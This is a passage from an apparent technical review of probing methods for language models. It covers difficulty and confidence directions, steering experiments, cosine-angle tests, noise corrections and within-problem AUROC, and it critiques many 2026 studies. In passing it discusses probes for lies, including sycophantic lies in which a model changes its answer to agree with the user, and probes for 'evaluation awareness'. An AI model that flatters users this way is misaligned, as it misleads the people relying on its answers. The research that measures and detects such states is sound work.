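| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is easier to decode in every row. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain this for the Qwen models, which answered each problem 50 times, but GPT-OSS-20B's success rates come from only five answers per problem. At the high setting, GPT-OSS-20B also solved 84% of the AMC problems by majority vote, which left less variation to predict. That may explain part of the fall from 0.58 to 0.40, but probably not all of it, because the AUROC for predicting majority-vote success also fell, from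 0.79 to 0.69, and AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of failures.

The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty predicted by the success probe also fell as the model reasoned for longer, from about 0.65 at the low reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the high one. At every setting, the success probe predicted the model's failures better than the human labels did. This is the main evidence that some difficulty is specific to the model.

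The paper also argues that reasoning length follows human difficulty rather than the model's chance of failing. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students found hard and less on problems it was likely to solve. But the model also fails more often on problems that students find hard, so these trends alone can't show whether human difficulty or the model's chance of failing drives length.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* tested how reinforcement learning affects its two kinds of probe. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems with GRPO, which here rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They fitted new probes at each training step. The probes for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, while those for model-derived difficulty lost up to half their performance in the early and middle layers.

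The researchers then removed the linear trend over training from both probe performance and accuracy. Checkpoints with better probes for human difficulty still had higher accuracy (regression coefficient +6.66, p < 0.001), while those with better probes for model-derived difficulty had slightly lower accuracy (−0.63, p = 0.022).

They infer that reinforcement learning strengthens the signal for human difficulty and overwrites the one for model difficulty. The evidence is one training run of one small model, and neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that the p-values probably overstate it. The GSM8K labels describe how hard the problems were for models on a public leaderboard, while the difficulties of the model in training were changing as it improved. A weaker probe for leaderboard difficulty therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost information about which problems are hard for it.

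### Wording, topic and language

The words-only baseline reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, so vocabulary alone can predict much of what the probes predict. AMC mixes contests of very different levels, and a problem's style may reveal which contest it came from. Question length explains little, with a correlation of 0.15. Surface features of the problems accounted for about half the variance in the predictions of the probe that Ishraq and colleagues trained on reasoning length.

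Lee and colleagues checked for this more directly. They trained probes on the last token of problems from DeepMath, a dataset of hard mathematics problems with difficulty labels that they describe as human ratings. They then computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing the part of each that other variables predict. They controlled for prompt length, topic and the entropy of the first output token, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for that token are.

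The correlation between the probe's score and the difficulty label fell from 0.85 to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.87 to 0.43 for a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and from 0.82 to 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, entropy and prompt length had correlations with difficulty of only 0.18 and 0.10, so they can't account for most of the fall, and topic must be the main reason. The probe may largely be detecting which branch of mathematics a problem belongs to, and some branches are harder than others.

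If advanced topics really are harder, controlling for topic removes some genuine difficulty, so 0.10 and 0.29 may understate the difficulty signal. Lee and colleagues also applied the DeepMath probes to 500 MATH problems without retraining them. The correlations with the human levels were 0.47 for Qwen, 0.25 for the DeepSeek version and 0.41 for Llama. The average correlations within the seven subjects were almost the same (0.49, 0.22 and 0.43), so the probes also detect something other than broad subject.

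After controlling for the probe, the correlation between output entropy and difficulty was close to zero in two of the models but 0.37 in Qwen. In Qwen, the probe and output entropy contain different information about difficulty.

In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate the AMC problems from English into 20 other languages, which changed the wording but not the problems. For each of four models, they trained a ridge probe on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested it on about 1,000 others in the same language or a different one.

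In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes tested in the language they were trained on had an average correlation of 0.82 and did best around layer 30. Probes tested in other languages averaged 0.78 and did best around layer 16. When a probe was fixed at the best layer for its training language, its correlation fell by 0.18 in another language. Using the earlier layer instead lowered the correlation in the training language by only 0.014. The other three models had the same pattern, although in Qwen3-8B the later of the two peaks was at layer 14 of 36.

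Civelli and colleagues interpret this as a shared estimate of difficulty that later layers turn into language-specific ones. The early signal is clearly more than English vocabulary, but part of it could come from numbers and formulas, which look much the same in every translation. The late layers add so little accuracy that they may not contain a second kind of difficulty. They could hold the same ranking of problems along directions that depend on the language. Either way, a difficulty direction fitted on a late layer as a control may fail when the language changes.

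### Interventions on the difficulty signal

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* also steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along its human-difficulty direction, at strengths from −3 (easier) to +3 (harder). At −3, accuracy on MATH problems rose at every level of predicted difficulty, answers became shorter, and the model wrote more code. Steering towards "harder" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, and only +1 raised it on hard ones.

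In the paper's example, the unsteered model repeated one meaningless word until it reached its length limit. With steering at −3, it wrote a short solution and got the right answer. The accuracy gains may come from breaking such loops, whether or not the model treats the problem as easier. The experiment compares steering only with no steering, so it can't show whether a random direction of the same size would have helped too. It also covers only one small model.

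In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues found four attention heads (parallel units of a layer's attention mechanism) that lowered the probe's predicted difficulty and four that raised it. Strengthening one group and weakening the other changed the prediction as expected, but Lee and colleagues had chosen the heads for their effect on that same probe.

A stricter test used a new probe and compared the chosen heads with random heads and with heads of similar activation size. Across three models and two directions of intervention, the chosen heads clearly outperformed both controls in only two of the six cases. In Qwen, shifting the chosen heads towards "easy" changed the new probe's score by −0.14, while the same shift in random heads changed it by −0.37.

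The effects on behaviour were also inconsistent. Qwen wrote shorter answers after a shift in either direction, while Llama wrote 267 more tokens after a shift towards "hard". Ishraq and colleagues found no change in reasoning length when they steered along their own difficulty direction. None of these experiments gives good evidence that a model uses a linear difficulty estimate to set the length of its output.

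### Correctness, confidence and difficulty

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used trivia questions to fit a direction that predicts whether a model will answer correctly, with the model's own success as the training label. They tested it on other kinds of question in six models. Their baseline was trained on the same trivia questions but used a text embedding, a numerical summary of the question produced by a separate model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models.

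| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text-embedding baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Single arithmetic operations | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The trivia direction transfers between factual topics and to simple sums such as 5 plus 2, but it fails on arithmetic that takes several steps. A direction trained on GSM8K word problems classified them with 65% to 67% accuracy, against about 50% for the trivia direction. The activations therefore contain some information about success on word problems, but along a different direction.

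The answer format may partly explain the failure to transfer. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 36% of the GSM8K problems in this study, whereas a smaller model from the same family solved 69% in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. The prompts probably led the models to answer without writing out their working, so the failure may not occur in models that reason first.

The main argument for calling this a confidence direction is that it correlates with "I don't know" replies. These replies counted as wrong answers in training, which by itself would lower their scores. But they scored lower than other wrong answers, which the training labels don't explain. Some confident-looking errors, such as a birth year that was off by one, also scored high.

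Task difficulty explains the evidence equally well. In one model, the highest-scoring correct answers about birth years were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which are easy questions for almost any language model. A direction that measured only how well known the person or city is would give the same result and would also transfer between people and cities.

Confidence and difficulty are also hard to separate here because the probe reads the last token of the question, where every attempt at a problem has the same activation. The best prediction of success from this position is the model's success rate on the question, which is also the definition of difficulty for that model. Confidence would differ from that rate only where the model is over- or underconfident, and training a probe on correctness does not push it to reproduce those errors.

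The direction is therefore best described as an estimate of how difficult a question is for the model, and this estimate overlaps with the model's confidence. To test whether it captures more than general difficulty, one could check whether a direction found in one model predicts that model's successes better than another model's successes on the same questions.

### One difficulty direction or several

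The results suggest that there are several related directions. Human difficulty and the model's success rate are different targets, even on the same problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that correctness directions from their smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal to one another, except those for cities and people. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a probe trained on MATH to predict Qwen2.5-Math-7B's success reached an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K, close to the 0.77 of a probe trained on GSM8K. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe trained on MATH reached 0.52 on GSM8K, compared with 0.64 for the one trained on GSM8K.

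A single label can also have more than one dimension. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) fits an IRT model that gives each planning problem two difficulties, one for each of two abilities. Ishraq and colleagues needed many directions to accurately predict a single label, reasoning length.

The right control depends on when the researcher reads the state. For a state read during an attempt, such as confidence in an answer the model is writing, the best difficulty label is the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem. This rate captures whatever makes the problem hard for that model, including things that no human rating would reflect. It must exclude the current attempt, whose outcome may be what the probe is meant to predict.

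For confidence read at the end of the question, controlling for the model's own success rate could erase the state under study, because an accurate sense of confidence would closely track that rate. Difficulty for a population of other models, like the measure Bao and colleagues used, is a better control, with human difficulty as a second. If the probe still predicts the model's success after controlling for both, it contains information specific to that model, although that could be knowledge of the topic rather than confidence.

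Reasoning length is a poor control for claims about effort, since a model that works harder will often write more. Whichever difficulty label a study uses, the study should fit the difficulty direction on the same kind of problems, in the same language, and at the same layer and token position as the state direction. Otherwise the difficulty direction may not transfer, and the state will then look more independent of difficulty than it is.

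## Measuring the angle between a state direction and a difficulty direction

A state direction and a difficulty direction are vectors in the same space, so researchers can measure the angle between them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular directions can still produce strongly correlated scores. Several papers nonetheless treat an angle near 90 degrees as evidence that a state is separate from difficulty, or that several states are separate from one another.

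### The test step by step

Researchers compute the cosine between a state direction w and a difficulty direction d from the same layer and token position, in the same coordinates. Fitting the two directions on separate sets of problems is best because it keeps them from sharing sampling error.

In the earlier example of six attempts at easy and hard problems, the direction for correctness was (2, −1). The easy attempts average (6.33, 1.33) and the hard ones (3.67, 3.67). Subtracting the hard mean from the easy mean gives a difficulty direction parallel to (8, −7). The cosine between the two directions is 23 / (√5 × √113) = 0.97, an angle of 15 degrees, so the supposed correctness direction is almost the same as the difficulty direction.

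The next step is to compare the cosine with chance. The cosine between two random directions in D dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√D. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation is 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have an angle between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees. Two unrelated vectors are therefore usually nearly perpendicular, even when one is a real direction and the other is pure noise.

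The last step is to project difficulty out of the state direction and test the probe again:

w⊥ = w − (w · d / ‖d‖²) d

In the example, this leaves a vector along (7, 8). The easy and hard attempts now have the same average score, 55, and the AUROC for correctness is still 0.67. With held-out data instead of six invented attempts, an unchanged AUROC would suggest that the direction contained something besides difficulty, while a fall to 0.5 would suggest that it didn't.

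The second test adds little when the cosine is near zero. The projection removes a share of w's squared length equal to the squared cosine, which is 94% in the example but only 1% when the cosine is 0.1. If w and d are nearly perpendicular, w⊥ is almost the same probe as w, so it will pass the second test whether or not it detects difficulty.

### Perpendicular directions with correlated scores

The angle depends only on the two vectors, but the correlation between their scores also depends on how the activations vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation is

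w′Σd / √((w′Σw)(d′Σd))

where w′ is w written as a row. This equals the cosine only when every dimension varies equally and independently of the others.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the scores along them are the two numbers themselves, which correlate at 0.8. The scores along (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) are uncorrelated, even though the angle between these directions is 129 degrees (cosine −0.62). If the first number were a confidence score and the second a difficulty score, someone who checked only the angle between their directions would miss the 0.8 correlation.

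The projection in the last step of the test has the same weakness, because it makes the vectors perpendicular but can leave their scores correlated. Subtracting (w′Σd / d′Σd) d from w instead makes the scores uncorrelated. In this example, it changes w from (1, 0) to (1, −0.8).

If w is the state probe's weight vector and d is the mean activation on hard problems minus the mean on easy ones, then w · d is the probe's average score on hard problems minus its average on easy ones. The two averages are therefore equal when w and d are exactly perpendicular. If d is instead the weight vector of a difficulty classifier, a right angle doesn't guarantee equal averages.

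Even when the difficulty direction d is a difference in means, a probe along the state direction w can have a small cosine with d and still separate hard problems from easy ones. Suppose d has a length of 5, w has a length of 1 and the cosine is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The average scores on hard and easy problems then differ by 0.5. If scores along w are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the state probe separates hard problems from easy ones with an AUROC of 0.76.

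Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, showed how much the covariance matters in a real model. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements, or honest answers from lies, in several kinds of data, and tested each probe on the other kinds. The plain cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variance in how well one probe worked on the other's data. The covariance-weighted cosine, which has the same formula as the score correlation above, explained 98%. In simulations, the plain cosine explained as little as 1% of the variance, while the weighted version always explained at least 95%.

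That near-perfect fit is partly a result of the arithmetic, because each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Its scores there nearly match the labels, so any other probe whose scores correlate with them will classify well too. Still, Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations have fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most of the entries in a weight vector hardly affect its scores but do affect its angle.

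The score correlation and the cosine also have different chance levels. For two random directions, the score correlation has a spread of about 1/√d, where d is the effective dimension, defined as (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With 100 effective dimensions, that spread is 0.1, compared with 0.011 for the cosine in 8,192 dimensions. A value of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable for the score correlation but nine times the chance spread for the cosine.

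*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares a probe for whether an answer is correct with one for whether the model will later commit to that answer or abstain. At layer 38, the probes' weight vectors had a cosine of −0.01. The paper also plots every trial by its two scores, which look roughly independent across the four combinations of correct or incorrect and commit or abstain. However, the correctness score separated the trials only weakly, and noise in a score tends to hide any relationship it has with other variables.

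In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and later judge whether each answer was right. A probe at layer 30, on the line break after the answer, predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. To test whether this probe was reading question difficulty, they compared its direction with one for P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The cosine between the two was +0.007, which they took as evidence that the probe was not reading difficulty.

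The behavioural results make that conclusion doubtful. The model got 75.5% of the questions right, and it endorsed 98% of its correct answers but only 68% of its incorrect ones. These rates imply a correlation of about 0.44 between being right and being endorsed. A working P(IK) probe predicts whether the model will be right, so its scores should also correlate with the verdicts, whatever the angle between the two directions. The cosine of 0.007 therefore doesn't establish that the verification probe detects more than difficulty, though it may well do so.

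### How noise pushes angles towards 90 degrees

Sampling error adds a random vector to each estimated direction. In many dimensions, two independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true directions. They lengthen the estimates but add little to their dot product, so the expected cosine shrinks towards zero.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) calculates the size of this effect for a difference of means. Let n be the number of examples in each class and ρ the distance between the true class means, divided by the standard deviation within a class along any one dimension. The expected cosine between directions from two disjoint halves of the data is then

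1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/D

The derivation assumes equal noise in every dimension. Real activations don't meet this assumption, but the formula still matched the paper's measured split-half cosines to within 0.0008 at every depth.

With 4,096 dimensions, 500 examples per class and ρ = 4, κ is 1.95 and the split-half cosine is 0.33. Two directions estimated from separate samples of 500 examples per class would have a cosine of 0.49, or an angle of 60 degrees. Under the same assumptions, each would still rank new examples with an AUROC of 0.98.

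The standard correction comes from psychological testing. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives it for correlations, and the same reasoning applies to cosines:

observed cosine = true cosine × √(r_w × r_d)

Here r_w and r_d are the reliabilities of the two directions, which the split-half cosines estimate.

Suppose a state direction and a difficulty direction are really the same, and each has a split-half cosine of 0.30. If the noise is independent, estimates of the two directions from half-samples will have a cosine of about √(0.30 × 0.30) = 0.30, which is an angle of about 73 degrees, even though the true angle is zero. Estimates from the full samples are more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), raises 0.30 to 0.46, so the angle between full-sample estimates would be about 63 degrees.

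Dividing the observed cosine by √(r_w × r_d) estimates what it would be without noise. With both reliabilities at 0.30, an observed 0.30 becomes 1, and an observed 0.05 becomes 0.17. The correction magnifies any error in the reliabilities, so it is not very useful when they are close to zero. It also assumes that the two directions have independent errors. Directions fitted on the same examples can share noise, which may lower or raise their cosine. Shared noise probably raised the cosine in Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku probes.

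Two papers compare the cosine between two directions with a split-half ceiling, which is the cosine between directions computed from random halves of the same data, instead of with 1. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) computes a direction for how a model grounds its answers under each of two framings. The ceiling for one framing was 0.942, and the cosine between framings was 0.21 lower, at about 0.73. At one layer, the gap was 0.40. Noise can't account for gaps that large, so the directions overlap but differ. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for directions associated with false negatives and false positives, and splits the data by patient.

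The choice of estimator affects how closely two estimated directions can align. Weight vectors were less stable than mean differences in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, so noise will push the angle between two weight vectors closer to 90 degrees than the angle between two mean differences.

### When difficulty has more than one direction

A single vector d may capture only part of the information about difficulty in the activations. If one direction tracks the length of a calculation and another tracks how advanced the topic is, a state direction could be perpendicular to the first and lie along the second. Ishraq and colleagues found information about difficulty at every layer of their models, but it was spread over many directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found fewer directions for a related property, whether a model's answer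 is correct. In each of 11 models, probes did best with 2 to 8 dimensions and did worse with more. In GPT-2, the score fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

The right comparison in these cases is between w and the whole subspace U that the difficulty directions span. The angle θ satisfies

cos θ = ‖P_U w‖ / ‖w‖

where P_U w is the part of w that lies inside the subspace. For a subspace of k dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about √(k/D). With eight difficulty directions in 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.044, or 87.5 degrees. With 100, it gives 0.16, or 81 degrees. An angle of 85 degrees would mean more overlap than chance in one case and less in the other.

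*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) relies on an angle to a subspace and shows why the chance level matters. Aadithiyan trained a small version of DreamerV3 on three simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart. The model learns to predict what will happen in its environment and carries a hidden state of 256 numbers from step to step. Aadithiyan examined whether this state tracks "confusion", meaning that the model's predictions have been poor for several steps in a row.

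The probe learned to predict whether surprise at the current step, measured as the divergence between the model's predictions and its observations, was above the median. On the cart task, a discounted count of recent surprising steps explained 80% of the variance in the probe's score, while surprise at the current step explained 52%. The score therefore reflects recent history as well as the current step.

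Aadithiyan reports that the confusion direction is 88.2 degrees from the top 50 principal components, the directions along which the hidden state varies most, and that 9% of its variance lies in the subspace they span. These figures are inconsistent. If 9% is the share of the direction's squared length inside the subspace, its angle to the subspace is about 73 degrees (cosine 0.3). An angle of 88.2 degrees would leave only 0.1% inside. The 88.2 degrees may be a typical angle to each individual component, since 9% spread evenly over 50 components would give angles of about 88 degrees.

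A random direction would have 50/256, or about 20%, of its squared length in the subspace, which is an angle of 64 degrees. If the 9% is right, the confusion direction is further outside the subspace than a random direction would be, but not almost entirely outside it. I would expect some of this difference from any classifier, because its weights tend to be large on dimensions with little variance, where a small change can be as informative as a large one elsewhere.

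Aadithiyan ran a more informative test, comparing states with the same current surprise but a ninefold difference in the model's error when reconstructing its observation. The probe separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.72 on the cart task and 0.65 on a reaching task, but 0.40 on a pendulum task, which is worse than guessing. The reported angle was between 88.0 and 89.4 degrees on all three tasks, so it did not indicate that the probe would fail this test on the pendulum task.

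Aadithiyan also removed the confusion direction from the hidden state. This lowered the probe's score by 0.586, whereas removing 50 random directions barely changed it. The score had to fall at first because the probe reads that direction, but half of the effect remained ten steps later. The model's prediction error on the next step did not clearly change, so the direction seems to record past trouble without controlling the accuracy of short-term predictions.

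### Six states at nearly right angles

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, make the broadest claim based on angles. They propose that a model has separate internal variables for six states: awareness of evaluation, assessment of its own ability, perceived risk, computational effort, the expertise of its audience, and intentionality (following the task strictly rather than exploring it). They constructed 200 pairs of prompts for each state. The prompts in each pair ask the same question with opposite framings. For effort, one prompt tells the model to answer immediately and the other tells it to take its time and show all its reasoning.

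The researchers trained logistic probes on the activations at the last prompt token at every layer, then computed the cosines between the weight vectors from each state's best layer. The table gives their main results for five models. "Transfer" is the accuracy of the same probes on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column shows how many of the six states shifted as predicted when the researchers steered along all six directions at once.

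| Model | Mean probe accuracy | Largest cosine | Variance of mean differences on one component | Mean transfer accuracy | Predicted shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.63 | 0.07 | 92% | 0.68 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 97% | 0.94 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.00 | 0.04 (three states only) | 72% | 0.80 | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.75 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.74 | 0.16 | 68% | 0.54 | 3 of 6 |

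The low cosines are weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the six states are structurally independent. In Qwen3-14B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.014. The cosine of 0.25 between evaluation awareness and intentionality is about 18 times that, so these two directions are clearly related. For the pairs with cosines close to zero, several features of the design would produce such values even if the states were not independent.

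Weak probes are one reason two directions can be nearly perpendicular. In the smallest model, the probe for intentionality was at chance (50%) and the one for audience expertise was barely above it (55%). In Llama-4-Scout, the audience expertise probe was 43% accurate. The weights of such probes are mostly noise, and in a high-dimensional space a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any other. All the accuracies for Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-235B are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the held-out sets had only about seven examples, although the paper reports 400 examples per state.

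The best layer for a probe also differs between states. In Qwen3-14B, it was between layers 4 and 6 for most states but layer 18 for audience expertise. Models can represent the same property along different directions at different depths, so a low cosine between directions from different layers may reflect the gap between layers rather than a difference between the states.

In every model, however, one principal component accounts for 68% to 97% of the variance of the six differences in means. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, and argue that the trained probes find separate directions within it. But both prompts in each pair have a framing, so subtracting the means should cancel out the effect of merely having one, though not a shared difference in tone or length.

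A more mundane explanation is that one long mean difference could account for most of the variance by itself, since principal components depend on the lengths of the vectors and activations usually grow larger in deeper layers. The cosines between the six mean differences would show which explanation is right. A more direct test of independence would be to apply each probe to the prompts for the other five states. If the evaluation probe also separated high-risk framings from low-risk ones, the two states would overlap even if the angle between their probes' weight vectors were large.

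The transfer results rule out probes that work only on mathematics or only on the original questions. They don't rule out probes that detect the framing's wording, because the SimpleQA prompts used the same templates. In Qwen3-30B, the effort probe was already perfect at the first layer. This is better explained by the probe detecting words such as "immediately" than by the model computing a state of effort.

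The steering results are mixed. Li and colleagues added or subtracted each direction while the model answered GSM8K questions, and scored the text with hand-weighted features such as length and hedging. In Qwen3-14B, steering towards high ability rather than low ability raised accuracy from 25% to 44%, but this was only a change from four correct answers to seven out of 16. The same intervention in the 30B model lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%. Effort steering in the 30B model gave the best result. Reversing the direction of steering shortened responses from 680 words to 491, while correct answers rose from 13 to 14 out of 16. In the smallest model, tested on 200 questions, effort steering shortened responses only from 290 words to 283.

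The paper describes audience expertise as readable but causally inert, with shifts smaller than 0.05, but its own table gives a shift of −0.50 for the 235B model. The joint steering experiment, on 16 SimpleQA questions, is also unconvincing. Across the five models, 16 of the 30 shifts went in the predicted direction, close to the 15 expected by chance. In one model five of six did, but random signs would do at least that well 11% of the time. The steering experiments also compare the directions only with no steering or opposite steering, so they don't show how large a shift a random direction would produce.

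Li and colleagues did not fit a difficulty direction. Each question appears with both framings, so a probe can't use the question's difficulty to classify the prompts, which is a strength of the design. But scores along the effort direction could still vary with difficulty when there is no framing, which is when a researcher would want to use the direction. Correlating the scores of unframed questions with their difficulty would test this and take little work.

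### Separating effort from difficulty

*Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models* does compare effort with difficulty, and removes some confounds first. It uses contrasting prompts to extract a direction associated with longer deliberation, from activations before the model starts to reason. It then applies a nullspace projection, which removes every part of a vector that lies in the span of a chosen set of directions. If the columns of C are those directions,

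w⊥ = w − C(C′C)⁻¹C′w

The confounds in this case include compliance with instructions and the style of the framing. Projecting them out is a useful addition to the basic test, because a prompt for careful thought differs from a prompt for a quick reply in many ways besides effort. But the projection can only remove confounds that the researcher has thought of and estimated well.

When the paper plotted the activations on their main principal components, task complexity formed a U shape, and a nonlinear probe classified it above chance. The paper therefore tests the purified direction against this nonlinear structure instead of a single difficulty vector, and finds no evidence that the two are entangled. That test is sensible for a curved representation, but the U shape doesn't rule out a linear difficulty direction. Principal component plots often show a simple gradient as an arch, and linear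 probes ranked difficulty well in other models.

Finding no entanglement is weak evidence of separation if the test can detect only strong entanglement. One could measure this sensitivity by adding known amounts of a complexity signal to the deliberation direction and finding the smallest amount the test detects.

Steering against the purified direction cut reasoning tokens by up to 22% on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The effect on code was smaller, and accuracy stayed within about 1% in most settings. The purified direction could still be a difficulty direction, because a model that treated every problem as easier might also write less. Checking whether a complexity probe's output changed during steering would help distinguish a state direction from a difficulty direction.

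Behavioural data help clarify what a separate effort direction would need to track. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) distinguishes difficulty registration (spending longer on harder problems) from deliberation allocation (how an agent distributes further work once it meets difficulty). The study measures people's response times and the length of models' reasoning, not activations, so it doesn't use a probe or measure the angle between directions.

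Wang measures registration by comparing problems. On H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles, five reasoning models wrote more on the puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. For allocation, Wang compares successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle with a regression:

log t = α + βc + β_M (c × M) + δ_agent + γ_item + ε

Here t is the time or reasoning length, c is 1 for a correct answer, and M is 1 for a model. The term γ_item gives each puzzle its own baseline to account for its difficulty, and δ_agent gives one to each kind of solver. The coefficient β_M measures how the relationship between correctness and t differs between models and people.

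It was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. In separate regressions, people's successful attempts at a puzzle took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful attempts were about 24% shorter than their failed ones. People and models somewhat agreed on which puzzles to spend more time on.

The pattern was similar on a test of intuitive reasoning, with a coefficient of −0.41. On relational reasoning the coefficient was −0.97, but when Wang analysed the two groups separately, successful attempts were longer in both. Each model also made only five to eight errors on that test. The models attempted each problem only once, so the results compare different models on the same problem, and we can't use them to measure how one model's effort varies between its own attempts.

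Reasoning length is a convenient label for fitting an effort direction, but it reflects both how difficult the model represents a problem to be and how much work it allocates. A direction fitted to raw length will combine the two, and its angle to a difficulty direction will depend on the mixture. Researchers could instead fit one direction to each problem's average length and another to how far each attempt departs from that average. The second would need several attempts per problem and activations recorded during those attempts.

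### One concept with many directions

The angle between the directions for two states is hard to interpret if two directions for the same state are just as far apart. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes on 16 sets of questions about facts, common sense, science, mathematics and code. Every probe was trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly, but at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B nearly all their weight vectors were close to orthogonal. Most probes also worked well only on the question set they were trained on.

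Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several distinct types of uncertainty, but their results could also have other explanations. The best probes for Llama-3.1-8B were only 58% to 76% accurate, depending on the dataset, so their directions may be noisy. Each probe may also rely on whatever predicts errors in its own dataset, such as an obscure name or a long calculation.

Some of the directions were less specific than the low cosines suggest. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on any one of three sets of mathematics word problems also predicted correctness on the other two. The published cosines come from Llama, so the same pairs may not have been both orthogonal and transferable. Still, they show the need to check how well two directions for one concept agree before treating a near-zero cosine as a sign of two different concepts.

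Poor transfer between kinds of data doesn't prove that they lack a shared direction either. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them, so there was a shared direction that training on one kind had not found. Similarly, a confidence direction from trivia and a difficulty direction from mathematics could be perpendicular even if the model has one signal for both.

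### What to report with an angle

High cosines are more informative than low ones. If w and d are estimated from separate problems and their cosine is close to the split-half ceiling, the two directions almost certainly overlap, because random directions in thousands of dimensions rarely have a cosine as high as 0.1. Researchers then need other evidence that the state probe measures confidence or effort. A cosine near zero is good evidence only that w and d are different vectors, and only if both are stable.

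Besides the stability figures for each direction, a useful report would give the cosine between the state and difficulty directions, with a confidence interval from resampling whole problems, and the same cosine corrected for noise. Interpreting that cosine requires knowing how well two directions for the same state agree across datasets or prompts. A cosine of 0.05 between state and difficulty means very little if the two state directions have a cosine of only 0.1 with each other, but it suggests a real difference if they have a cosine of 0.8. Where several difficulty labels are available, the report should also give the angle between the state direction and the subspace spanned by the difficulty directions, along with the angle expected by chance.

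On held-out problems, the study should also report how the state score correlates with both the difficulty score and the difficulty labels, since a weak difficulty probe can make the correlation between the two scores too low. It should then subtract the part of the state score that difficulty predicts and test whether the remainder still detects the state. This test is stricter than projecting out the difficulty direction d, because it accounts for how activations vary together.

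None of these figures controls for difficulty that the labels miss, and a linear correction leaves any nonlinear relationship in place. Comparing attempts at the same problem avoids both limitations because it doesn't require measuring difficulty.

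## Testing a probe with the problem held fixed

When a model attempts the same problem several times, random sampling makes the attempts differ, and often some succeed while others fail. A probe that scores the successful attempts higher must be detecting something about the attempts themselves, because the problem's difficulty is the same for all of them.

### How the pooled AUROC mixes two comparisons

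Most papers report an AUROC pooled across problems, which measures how often a probe scores a correct attempt above an incorrect one. Some of these pairs of attempts come from the same problem, but most come from different problems, and a probe can rank those correctly by detecting which problem is easier.

Bulut separates the two kinds of pair. Suppose problem c has s_c right attempts and f_c wrong ones, and the totals over all problems are S and F. There are S × F pairs, of which Σ s_c f_c come from the same problem. The share of same-problem pairs is

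λ = Σ s_c f_c / (S × F)

An average over all pairs is the weighted average of its two parts, so

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

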